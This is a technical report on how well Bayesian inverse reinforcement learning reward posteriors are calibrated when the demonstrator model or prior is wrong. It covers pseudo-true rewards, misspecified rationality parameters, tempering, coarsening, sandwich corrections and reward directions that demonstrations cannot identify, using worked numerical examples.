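# Calibration of Reward Posteriors When the Demonstrator Model or Prior Is Wrong

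## What a reward posterior is and what calibration asks of it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's goals from a record of their behaviour, such as the routes a driver took. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over possible goals, while other versions return a single best guess. A robot can rely on this distribution to decide when to act only if the probabilities are right. It can then ask for another demonstration, or hand the decision to a person, while the probability is spread across many goals, and act once it is concentrated.

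### From behaviour to a distribution over rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task by its states, its actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state or step, and a discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a possibly random rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected discounted return from taking it and acting well afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for the reward function given a sample of a policy's choices.

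The search rarely has one answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2007 paper that introduced the Bayesian version, give a four-state example in which the expert's favoured action leads from one state back to itself or on to two others, at random. A high reward in any one of those three states would account for the choice. They therefore applied Bayes' theorem to the whole set of candidate rewards. In the notation of later papers, with D for the demonstrations and R for a reward function, the result is

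P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ [ exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b; R)) ]

The left-hand side is the reward posterior. The product runs over every observed pair of state s and action a, and the sum runs over every action b available to the demonstrator in that state. The fraction is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. It serves as the demonstrator model, the assumed rule that turns a reward function into behaviour.

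The prior P(R) specifies which reward functions are possible and how plausible each one is before any demonstration is observed. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the analyst knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have little reward, and a Beta prior for planning tasks with a few valuable goal states.

The rationality parameter β sets how much a single choice counts as evidence. Suppose one action is better than another by one unit. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks between them at random, at β = 1 the better action wins 73% of the time, and at β = 5 it wins more than 99% of the time. Seeing the demonstrator choose an action once multiplies the observer's odds that it is one unit better, rather than one unit worse, by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 5. An observer who sets β too high will therefore treat a mistake as strong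 evidence that the worse action is better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that after a suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

In this report, a higher β always means a more reliable demonstrator. Other papers use symbols and names inconsistently, so the only dependable way to interpret the parameter is to check whether it multiplies or divides. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the same quantity. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), which recovers rewards from language models trained on demonstrations, divides by β, so a higher value means more random choice. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) calls β a temperature although it multiplies the Q-value, and *Showing versus Doing* (2026) calls λ an "inverse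 temperature" although it divides the Q-value.

### What Bayes' theorem promises

A 90% credible interval is a range that holds 90% of the posterior probability. Analysts usually get one by drawing many samples from the posterior, sorting them and cutting 5% off each end. Coverage is how often, over repeated trials, intervals built this way contain the true value. A method is calibrated when coverage matches the stated probability at every level, so that, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) defines calibration over trials drawn from the prior predictive distribution, meaning datasets simulated from the assumed prior and the assumed model.

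Bayes' theorem guarantees a calibrated posterior if the analyst's prior and likelihood are the ones that generated the true value and the data. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) describe the setting in *Approximate posterior recalibration*. In each round, a true value is drawn from the prior, data are drawn from the likelihood given that value, and an analyst who knows both distributions computes the posterior. Among all rounds that produce the same data, the true values follow the posterior, because the posterior is the conditional distribution of the true value given the data. A 90% posterior interval therefore contains the true value in 90% of those rounds, whatever the data. The guarantee is an average over rounds and holds at any sample size.

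Average coverage can hide large differences between individual values, which are easy to calculate in a model that *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses as an illustration. An unknown number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one measurement of it has normal noise with the same standard deviation. The 90% credible interval is then half the measurement, plus or minus 1.16. Over repeated measurements, the interval contains the unknown number 98% of the time if the number is 0, 63% if it is 2, and 25% if it is 3. Averaged over the prior, coverage is 90%.

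This matters for reward learning because a household robot serves one family, whose reward function is a single draw from the prior. Even if the prior and demonstrator model are correct, the intervals will tend to be wider than necessary when the family wants things that are typical under the prior, and can miss far more often than stated when it wants something unusual. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to applied Bayesian statistics, cautions more generally that Bayesian inference is calibrated on average over the prior, "not for any single parameter value".

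### Rewards, actions and regret

A reward posterior gives probabilities for reward values, the demonstrator's next actions, and the regret of the learned policy. It can be calibrated for one of these and badly miscalibrated for another. Reward values are the numbers the reward function assigns to states. Regret is the return lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the best one.

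Users often care most about regret. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Brown and Niekum's method samples many reward functions from the posterior, computes how much the robot's policy would lose under each, and takes a high quantile of those losses as an upper bound. If the bound is too high, the robot asks for more demonstrations. The bound should rarely fall below the true loss, whereas an overestimate mostly makes the robot more cautious than necessary. Regret also has no natural unit. Doubling every reward doubles the regret without changing the best policy, so Brown and Niekum first fix the scale by making the absolute values of the reward weights sum to one.

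A small example shows how calibration can differ for reward, behaviour and regret. A commuter chooses each morning between a bus, whose reward is known to be 0, and a train, whose true reward is 1. The commuter follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and so takes the train on 73% of mornings. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 2 would infer from a 73% preference that the train's reward is 0.5. After a thousand mornings, the observer's 90% interval for the reward will typically run from about 0.44 to 0.56. This interval misses the true value, and more mornings would only narrow it around 0.5. The posterior still predicts the commuter's behaviour well. Its 90% interval for the share of train mornings runs from about 71% to 75%, and such intervals contain the true share about 90% of the time. The posterior is also right about regret, since a machine choosing for the commuter will take the train,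 and the posterior correctly implies that this loses nothing.

Then a bicycle becomes available, with a known reward of 0.75. The machine now picks the bicycle, and the posterior assigns almost no probability to any regret, but the true regret is 0.25. The observer's model also predicts that the commuter would take the bicycle on 55% of mornings, but the commuter would take it on only 36% and still prefer the train. These errors could not be detected from the model's predictions of the old choice, which were accurate.

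The reverse mismatch can arise if the bus's reward is also unknown. The commuter's choices then identify the difference between the train and bus rewards but not their common level, so in the exact posterior the two rewards rise and fall together. An approximation that gets the interval for each reward right but treats the two as independent is calibrated for reward values, but its predictions of which option the commuter will take are much too uncertain.

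### Where miscalibration comes from

The calibration guarantee from Bayes' theorem can fail because the computation is approximate, because the prior is wrong or excludes the true reward, or because the demonstrator model is wrong. There are also directions in reward space that no demonstration can determine, and calibration along them depends entirely on the prior.

Approximate computation is the easiest of these to detect. Exact posteriors usually can't be computed, and Cai and colleagues note that approximations can give intervals that are too narrow. Talts and colleagues developed simulation-based calibration to test for this. In IRL, the tester draws a reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations from the demonstrator model, runs the inference algorithm, and records where the true value ranks among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, the ranks are evenly spread if the algorithm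 is correct and pile up at both ends if its posteriors are too narrow. The miscalibration can be large. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested AVRIL, an older fast approximation, on simulated grid tasks. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states and the expert's true action probabilities in 73% of cases. A slower sampling method reached 89% and 91% on the same tasks.

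Cai and colleagues repair such intervals by stretching them. When they deliberately shrank a known posterior to a third of its proper width, their procedure recovered a stretching factor of about 3. But the simulated data in both the test and the repair come from the assumed model, so an algorithm can pass the test and still be wrong about real people. Talts and colleagues say explicitly that their check covers only computation and does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

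An unidentifiable direction is a change to the reward function that does not affect the predicted demonstrations. The standard example is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This shifts every Q-value in state s by −Φ(s), and the shift cancels between the numerator and denominator of the Boltzmann fraction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even complete knowledge of a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average fixed. Two rewards that differ only in these ways keep the relative odds they had in the prior, however many demonstrations are observed. The intervals are still calibrated if the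 prior is right, but no amount of data will correct them if it is wrong.

In other directions, a wrong prior does less lasting harm if it gives the true reward some probability, because enough demonstrations will outweigh it. Demonstrations cannot correct a prior that gives the true reward zero probability, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. If the observer's candidate rewards depend only on travel time but the commuter really wants a seat, the posterior will settle on some value of time and keep narrowing around it.

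Ramachandran and Amir's experiments combined a wrong prior with a wrong demonstrator model. They drew the true rewards from Gaussian distributions but used a uniform prior for inference, and their simulated experts were a partly trained learning agent and a short-sighted planner, neither of them Boltzmann-rational. They reported that the posterior was very close to the true distribution of rewards, and supported this with a pair of scatter plots for two states of one 16-state task. The plots are encouraging but don't show how often an interval contained the true reward.

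When the demonstrator is a person, the demonstrator model is the hardest part to get right. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) points out that Bayesian inference can accommodate a different model of the expert by changing the likelihood, but someone still has to choose the model. Skalse and Abate argue that the standard choices are all far simpler than human behaviour, and that outside narrow domains nobody can realistically avoid misspecification. Statisticians know from other fields that the usual credible intervals need not have their stated coverage under a misspecified model (see, for instance, *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials*, 2025).

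In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans warned about what a wrong demonstrator model could do to IRL as a way of learning human values, and credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with having raised many similar points. In their main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The effort lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the observer wants to infer how much she values having the task done. Alice puts it off until the last possible day. A fully rational agent would do it at once or never, so under an IRL model that assumes optimal choice plus random noise, each day of waiting is evidence that she does not care. After six days, this model gives a very high probability that the task is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because noise is now the model's explanation for the whole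 sequence. A second model, which allows that Alice may give too much weight to immediate effort, never gives a high probability that she does not care.

Alice's case is a toy problem, so it shows that false confidence can happen but not how often it does. The first model inferred β, which sets the amount of noise, along with the reward, and it still made the error on day six.

Accurate prediction does little to rule out a wrong reward, as in the commuter example. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a slightly flawed model of the real goal may well do worse. They also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory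 that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, so observing him in more of them would not reveal the error.

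## Theory of what the posterior settles on when the demonstrator model is wrong

More demonstrations narrow a reward posterior whether or not the demonstrator model is right. When the model is wrong, the posterior usually narrows around the reward that best reproduces the person's behaviour under that model, which can be quite different from what the person wants. Statisticians began to work out the general theory in the 1960s. It applies to IRL with little change because a reward function, like any other unknown parameter, sets the probabilities of the data.

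### The pseudo-true reward

Suppose two candidate rewards start with equal prior probability. Each choice the learner observes multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of that choice's probabilities under the two rewards. After n independent choices, the log odds are about n times the average log ratio, so the odds grow exponentially in favor of the reward under which the choices have the higher average log probability.

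The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly a candidate fits, as the average over real data of the log of the ratio of the true probability to the candidate's probability. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) uses the approximation that the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−n × KL divergence), where n is the number of observations. Because n multiplies the divergence, even a slight difference in fit determines which candidate the posterior favors once n is large.

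The reward with the smallest divergence is the pseudo-true reward. For demonstrations made up of separate choices, it is

R* = argmin over R of Σ d(s) Σ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / π_R(a | s) ]

The outer sum runs over states s and the inner sum over actions a. The weight d(s) is the share of the observed choices made in state s. In that state, the real person takes action a with probability π(a | s), while the demonstrator model, given reward R, predicts it with probability π_R(a | s). The argmin is the reward in the hypothesis space that makes the total smallest. If the demonstrator model is correct and the hypothesis space includes the true reward, the total is zero at the true reward and at any other reward that predicts the same behaviour.

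The basic limit result comes from Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set called the "asymptotic carrier". This set depends on the model, the range of the prior and the actual distribution of the data. It can contain several points, and the posterior need not converge within it.

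For example, suppose a person is indifferent between A and B, but the prior allows only that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1. If the learner assumes β = 1, the log odds that A is better equal the number of A choices minus the number of B choices, which follows an unbiased random walk. After 10,000 choices, there is a 93% chance that the two counts differ by at least ten, in which case the posterior favours one of the two false claims by at least 22,000 to 1. With enough further data, it will come to favour the other.

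This is an extreme case. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, and showed that exponential models meet them under mild assumptions. These include the Boltzmann model for a one-off choice between options with unknown rewards.

### What a wrong β does

Suppose a person prefers A to B by θ = 1 and chooses with β = 0.5, while the learner assumes β = 1. The person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62% of the time. The learner's model gives the same probability when θ = 0.5, so the KL divergence is zero there and 0.5 is the pseudo-true value.

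With a flat prior, the learner's 95% interval typically runs from about 0.10 to 0.90 after 100 choices and from 0.37 to 0.63 after 1,000. Over repeated trials, the interval contains the true value of 1 about a third of the time after 100 choices and less than once in a million trials after 1,000.

As with the commuter, checking the model's predictions would not reveal the error. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) discusses the same problem in economics, for a common method that estimates a treatment's effect from a single source of outside variation. The method has one measured relationship and one unknown, so some value of the unknown always fits, but that value can differ from the average effect a policymaker needs.

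In the Boltzmann model, β appears only in its product with the Q-values, and scaling every reward by a positive factor scales every Q-value by the same factor. A learner who assumes the wrong value of β therefore settles on the true reward multiplied by the person's β and divided by the assumed one, provided the prior allows rewards of that size. This multiplier is positive, so it does not change the ranking of A and B. It also does not change the best policy in any new environment, as long as the inferred reward includes everything that matters there.

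The scale of the inferred reward matters when the learner combines it with a quantity already measured in the right units. Suppose that in a new situation A carries an extra penalty of 0.7 but is still better than B by 0.3. The learner puts A's advantage before the penalty at 0.5, so it calculates that B is better by 0.2. It would get this decision wrong about 81% of the time after observing 100 choices, and more than 99.8% of the time after 1,000 more. After 1,000 choices, it would also typically be 99.9% sure that B is better. The commuter's bicycle example has the same problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards meant for use in new environments. It assumes a known temperature and reports that a wrong one adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

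The inferred ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the person is equally reliable in every choice. Suppose A is worth 1 more than a baseline and B is worth 2 more. The person compares A with the baseline when rested, with β = 2, and B with the baseline when tired, with β = 0.5. A learner who assumes β = 1 throughout will settle on 2 for A and 1 for B, which reverses their order.

The pseudo-true reward also depends on which choices the person faced, through the weights d(s). Suppose the person with θ = 1 and β = 0.5 always incurs a penalty of 2 for choosing A, and the learner knows this. The person picks A 38% of the time, and a learner who assumes β = 1 settles on θ = 1.5, compared with 0.5 when there is no penalty. If a coin toss decides each time whether the penalty is 0 or 2, the two errors cancel and the pseudo-true value is exactly 1.

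Yet the model fits this dataset worst. It predicts that the person will take A 73% of the time at the low cost and 27% at the high one, when the real figures are 62% and 38%. The model fits the single-cost datasets perfectly, but they give the wrong answer. However, a learner who treats β as unknown could use the misfit in the coin-toss data to estimate β.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result about how far the pseudo-true reward can be from the true one for a given error in the demonstrator model.

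### When the width is wrong as well

A posterior can also be too narrow or too wide as a description of the pseudo-true reward itself. The main result here is a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The original theorem states that, with a correct model and plenty of data, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose spread matches the real sampling error, so that credible intervals have roughly their stated coverage. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the model is wrong. Write θ* for the pseudo-true value and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. For large n, and under regularity conditions,

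posterior for θ ≈ Normal( θ̂, V⁻¹ / n )

sampling distribution of θ̂ ≈ Normal( θ*, V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n )

V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*, or how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away. J measures how much individual observations differ in the direction they shift θ. It is the average squared score over the real data, where the score is the derivative of an observation's log-probability with respect to θ. With several parameters, V and J are matrices, and J is the average of the score vector times its transpose.

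The second covariance is called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The two spreads agree when the model is correct, because J then equals V, but either can be larger when the model is wrong. Bochkina (2022), a review of these theorems, notes that in regular models the sandwich covariance is also the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator of θ* can achieve when the true model is unknown.

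In the basic A-or-B example, V and J are both 0.235, so the nominal 95% interval has the right width and contains its target, 0.5, about 95% of the time, but that target is wrong. In the coin-toss version, the target is correct, but V is 0.197 and J is 0.247, so the posterior's standard deviation is about 11% too small and a nominal 95% interval contains the target about 92% of the time.

Much larger errors are possible. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the analyst estimates the mean of a normal distribution and assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². The posterior correctly centres on the sample mean, but its width does not depend on σ. Coverage therefore falls towards 0 as σ² grows and rises towards 1 as σ² shrinks.

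Dependent data can produce an error of this size in IRL. The usual likelihood treats every recorded step as a new decision, but people often decide once and then carry on. For example, a driver might pick a lane once and stay in it for 20 recorded time steps. Halving the interval between steps would double the apparent evidence, although the driver has made no more decisions.

Suppose each decision fills 20 steps and the learner counts these as 20 independent choices. The estimate still centres on the right value if β is correct, because the share of A choices is unaffected. But the posterior's variance is too small by a factor of 20, so its standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 4.5, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 34% of the time. This is Kleijn and van der Vaart's normal example with σ² = 20.

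Fifty decisions by a person with θ = 1 and β = 1 would fill 1,000 steps. The learner's 95% interval would typically run from 0.86 to 1.14, but a calibrated one would run from 0.37 to 1.63. More data narrows both intervals at the same rate, so the learner's coverage stays at 34%.

### Repairs that change the width

Statisticians have proposed several ways to make a posterior's uncertainty more accurate when the model may be wrong. Three of the best known are tempering, coarsening and sandwich corrections.

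Tempering raises the likelihood to a power α before combining it with the prior:

P_α(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D | R)^α

At α = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at α = 0 the data have no effect. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) proves that for large n, tempering with a fixed α leaves the centre unchanged and widens the posterior as if the sample held αn observations instead of n. The theorem also allows for dependent data. With 20 recorded steps per decision, α = 1/20 therefore restores the correct width.

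If the posterior's centre is wrong, tempering only makes the learner less sure of a wrong answer. Avella Medina and colleagues argue that this still helps. They consider an analyst who thinks there is a small chance, shrinking as the data grow, that the model is wrong. If the analyst reports the ordinary posterior, the expected KL divergence between it and the posterior a correct model would give grows linearly with the size of the error, but with a well-tuned tempered posterior it grows only logarithmically.

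Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, used tempering against a different problem, a posterior that fails to find even the pseudo-true value. They simulated regression data in which about half the points were ordinary noisy observations and the rest lay exactly on the true line, then fitted models with equal noise at every point. The simplest model was the best available and had substantial prior probability, but as the sample grew, the posterior put most of its weight on increasingly complicated models that predicted badly. Standard convergence theorems rule this out only under stronger conditions than a correct model needs, so a learner cannot assume that the posterior will settle near the pseudo-true reward at a realistic sample size.

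Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses α from the data. For each candidate α, it goes through the observations in order, predicting each one from the tempered posterior based on the earlier observations. It scores the average loss of single parameter values drawn from that posterior, then chooses the α with the lowest total. It scores single draws because the average of many poor models can predict well even when none of them does. In one example with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose α of about 0.4 and predictions became very good. SafeBayes can move the centre of the posterior towards the pseudo-true value, which helped here because the pseudo-true model contained the correct regression line. In the A-or-B example, it would move the centre back to 0.5.

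There is still no settled way to choose α. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared five methods on simulated regressions. When the model omitted a relevant variable, SafeBayes and one form of cross-validation chose a roughly constant α, while another form of cross-validation chose values that shrank towards zero roughly as 1/n. Some methods choose an infinite α for some datasets, which collapses the posterior to a single point. When demonstrations are overcounted, an analyst may do better to work out how many separate decisions the person made.

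Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior assumes that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that came from the model. It conditions on the model's data being close to the observations in KL divergence, rather than identical to them. If the allowed distance has an exponential distribution with mean 1/c, the result for n observations is approximately a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/(1 + n/c). The effective sample size is then 1/(1/n + 1/c), which never exceeds c, so the posterior eventually stops narrowing as more data arrives.

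They illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair when recording errors could shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which gives c = 1,250. If 51% of flips are heads, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects the fair-coin hypothesis, while the coarsened posterior still favours it. At 56%, both posteriors reject it.

The coarsened posterior is at least designed to allow for a gap between the truth and the best fit, but the analyst has to specify how large that gap might be. In the A-or-B example, the model predicts that a person with θ = 1 will choose A 73% of the time, but the real share is 62%. Allowing for a discrepancy that large means setting c to roughly 40. The 95% interval would then run from about −0.1 to 1.1 even with unlimited data. It would include the true value but could no longer establish that the person prefers A.

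A sandwich correction replaces the posterior's covariance with an estimate of V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. Müller, in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (2013), proposes an artificial posterior with this covariance, a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Unlike tempering with a single power, the correction can widen the posterior in some directions and narrow it in others. It fixes overcounting only if the analyst treats each whole decision as one observation when estimating J. Treating the 20 steps as separate observations makes J equal to V, so the correction has no effect. Müller also warns, in a passage that Andrews and colleagues quote, that such inference makes sense only if the analyst wants to know the pseudo-true parameter.

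Andrews and colleagues conclude that acting on a pseudo-true value is justified only in special cases. It requires a prior that treats the model's error as negligible and, even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong, still treats the error as being as small as possible. Small changes to such a prior can remove the justification. They propose intervals for the true parameter that are centred on the pseudo-true value and widen in proportion to a measure of misfit. These intervals have correct coverage on average under a whole class of priors about the model's error. But the method requires more measured quantities than unknowns, and the basic A-or-B example has one of each, so there is no misfit to measure.

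The table below shows the repairs applied to two datasets of 1,000 recorded choices. The true θ is 1 in both, and the learner starts with β = 1 and a flat prior. The 95% intervals are for data in which the share of A choices equals its long-run average.

| Method | 1,000 independent choices, person's β = 0.5 | 50 decisions of 20 steps each, person's β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
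| Tempered, α = 1/20 | −0.07 to 1.07 | 0.37 to 1.63 |
| Coarsened, c = 100 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 1.46 |
| Sandwich, one observation per decision | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.37 to 1.63 |
| Assumed β lowered to 0.5 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 1.72 to 2.28 |

In the first dataset, tempering, coarsening and the sandwich correction all leave the centre at 0.5. They adjust how strongly the data count or how wide the posterior is, but the learner cannot tell 1 from 0.5 using the data without knowing the person's β. The tempered interval includes 1 only because it is so wide. After 100,000 choices it would run from 0.44 to 0.56 and exclude 1.

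Lowering β is the only change in the table that moves the centre. It is easy to confuse with tempering, since both seem to tell the learner to trust each choice less. Compare the term that one observed choice contributes to the likelihood when the analyst tempers by α and when the analyst multiplies β by α:

tempering: exp(αβ Q(s, a)) / [ Σ exp(β Q(s, b)) ]^α

lowering β: exp(αβ Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(αβ Q(s, b))

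Tempering the Boltzmann likelihood and assuming a noisier demonstrator give the same numerator but different denominators. The denominator depends on the reward, so this difference changes which reward fits best. Grünwald and van Ommen point out a similar difference in linear regression between tempering and assuming noisier data. There the two differ only by a factor that depends on the noise level, so they affect the coefficients identically if the noise level is fixed and the prior is the same. In the Boltzmann model they differ even when everything except the reward is fixed.

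With a flat prior, lowering β stretches the whole posterior away from zero. This is the right correction if the person is less reliable than the learner assumed, as in the first dataset, but it does not correct for overcounting. If an analyst noticed that the posterior from the 50 decisions was overconfident and lowered β from 1 to 0.05 instead of tempering by 1/20, the resulting interval would run from about 17 to 23, though the true value is 1. The learner would also be exactly as certain as before that the person prefers A.

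## Theory of the reward directions that demonstrations cannot identify

A learner can fail to determine the reward even with the right demonstrator model, the true reward in its hypothesis space and unlimited demonstrations, because demonstrations cannot identify some reward directions. Calibration along those directions always depends on the prior.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Suppose a driver at a junction can take a coast road to a beach or an inland road to a town. Under reward A, driving along the coast gives a reward of 1 and stopping at the beach gives 0. Under reward B, the drive gives 0 and the stop, one step later, gives 1.11. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later reward of 1.11 has a present value of 1, so the Q-value of the coast road is 1 under both rewards. If all other rewards are 0, a Boltzmann driver with β = 1 takes the coast road 73% of the time in either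 case.

Rewards A and B differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Setting Φ to −1.11 at the beach and 0 everywhere else turns A into B. We can infer from the driver's behaviour how much they value the coast road together with everything that follows from it, but not how much of that value comes from the road itself.

Redistribution over successor states, which moves reward between the outcomes of an action, covers any change that satisfies

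Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

for every state and action, where the sums run over next states s′. If a fishing trip ends with or without a catch with equal probability, the rewards for the two outcomes could be 1 and 1, or 11 and −9. Both pairs average 1, so they make the trip equally attractive. The reward for an outcome that never happens can take any value at all.

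Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, R₂ = cR₁. This never changes which action is best, so a demonstrator who always acts optimally gives no information about c. A Boltzmann demonstrator with a known β does, because it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. For example, doubling the rewards would raise how often the driver takes the coast road from 73% to 88%. If β is unknown, the scale is undetermined again.

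An optimal demonstrator hides much more than the scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. Ψ acts as the value of each state under the new reward. The condition fixes the optimal actions but lets every other action be worse by any amount. The table gives that paper's results for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data and a known β wherever choices are noisy.

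| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions, including scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| A Boltzmann policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| A maximum-causal-entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Trajectories sampled from either noisy policy | The same, plus any change to steps the person can never reach |
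| Noisy comparisons between pieces of trajectory | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Noiseless comparisons between pieces of trajectory | Scaling, changes to impossible steps and, in some tasks, other changes that keep rewards in the same order |

The maximum-causal-entropy model is similar to the Boltzmann model, but it uses a soft Q-value in place of the Q-value. The soft Q-value is the expected return if the person keeps choosing noisily in future, plus a small bonus for that randomness.

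For this model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for every reward that could lie behind an observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The function v can assign any number to each state, and each choice of v gives a different reward that produces the same behaviour. In a task with 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy provides only 80 independent numbers, because the five action probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining 20 are the values of v, one for each state. Changing v is equivalent to potential shaping averaged over next states. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this analysis lets the reward depend only on the state and action. It therefore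 leaves out redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same.

The table's favorable result for comparisons relies on comparing segments of different lengths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, study the more common practice of comparing segments of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step then changes nothing the learner sees, but it can change whether the best policy finishes a task early or keeps going. They prove that when trajectories can differ in length, preferences may not identify even the optimal policies under the usual model, in which people prefer the segment with more total reward. Preferences do identify them under a model in which people prefer the segment with less regret. What the data can identify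 therefore depends on the assumed model of the person, and including unknown biases in that model adds further ambiguity, since a bias can be mistaken for a reward.

### Why the posterior keeps the prior's odds

If rewards A and B give every possible dataset D the same probability, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [ P(D | A) / P(D | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ] = P(A) / P(B)

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the trips never change the odds. A learner who starts out thinking it equally likely that the driver enjoys the road or the beach will still think so after a million trips.

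The same argument applies to continuous rewards. Let φ stand for everything about the reward that demonstrations can determine, and ψ for the rest. The likelihood depends only on φ, so

P(φ, ψ | D) = P(φ | D) × P(ψ | φ)

The demonstrations update the first factor, the distribution of φ, but leave the second, the distribution of ψ given φ, exactly as the prior set it. The marginal distribution of ψ can still shift and narrow as the learner learns about φ, but only if the prior makes ψ depend on φ.

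The commuter's choice between a train and a bus shows how misleading that narrowing can be. Call their rewards r1 and r2, both unknown, so that with a known β the choices reveal only δ = r1 − r2. If the prior makes r1 and r2 independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances σ₁² and σ₂², then once δ is known

r1 ~ Normal( δσ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) )

If both prior variances are 1, unlimited data reduce the variance of r1 only to 1/2, which lowers its standard deviation from 1 to 0.71. If the prior variances are 1 for the train and 0.01 for the bus, the standard deviation of r1 falls from 1 to about 0.1. Learners with these two priors have seen the same behaviour, so the second learner's extra confidence about the train comes entirely from its assumption about the bus.

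Suppose δ = 1 and the bicycle, with its known reward of 0.75, is again an option. The learner with equal variances has a 90% interval for r1 from −0.66 to 1.66 and gives the train a 36% chance of beating the bicycle. The learner who was confident about the bus has an interval from 0.83 to 1.15 and puts the chance at 99%. The first learner would therefore recommend the bicycle and the second the train, and observing more choices between the train and bus would not reduce their disagreement.

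The narrow interval is calibrated if the standard deviation of bus rewards between people really is 0.1. If it is 0.5 and δ is known exactly, the learner's 90% intervals for r1 would contain the true value for only about 26% of commuters.

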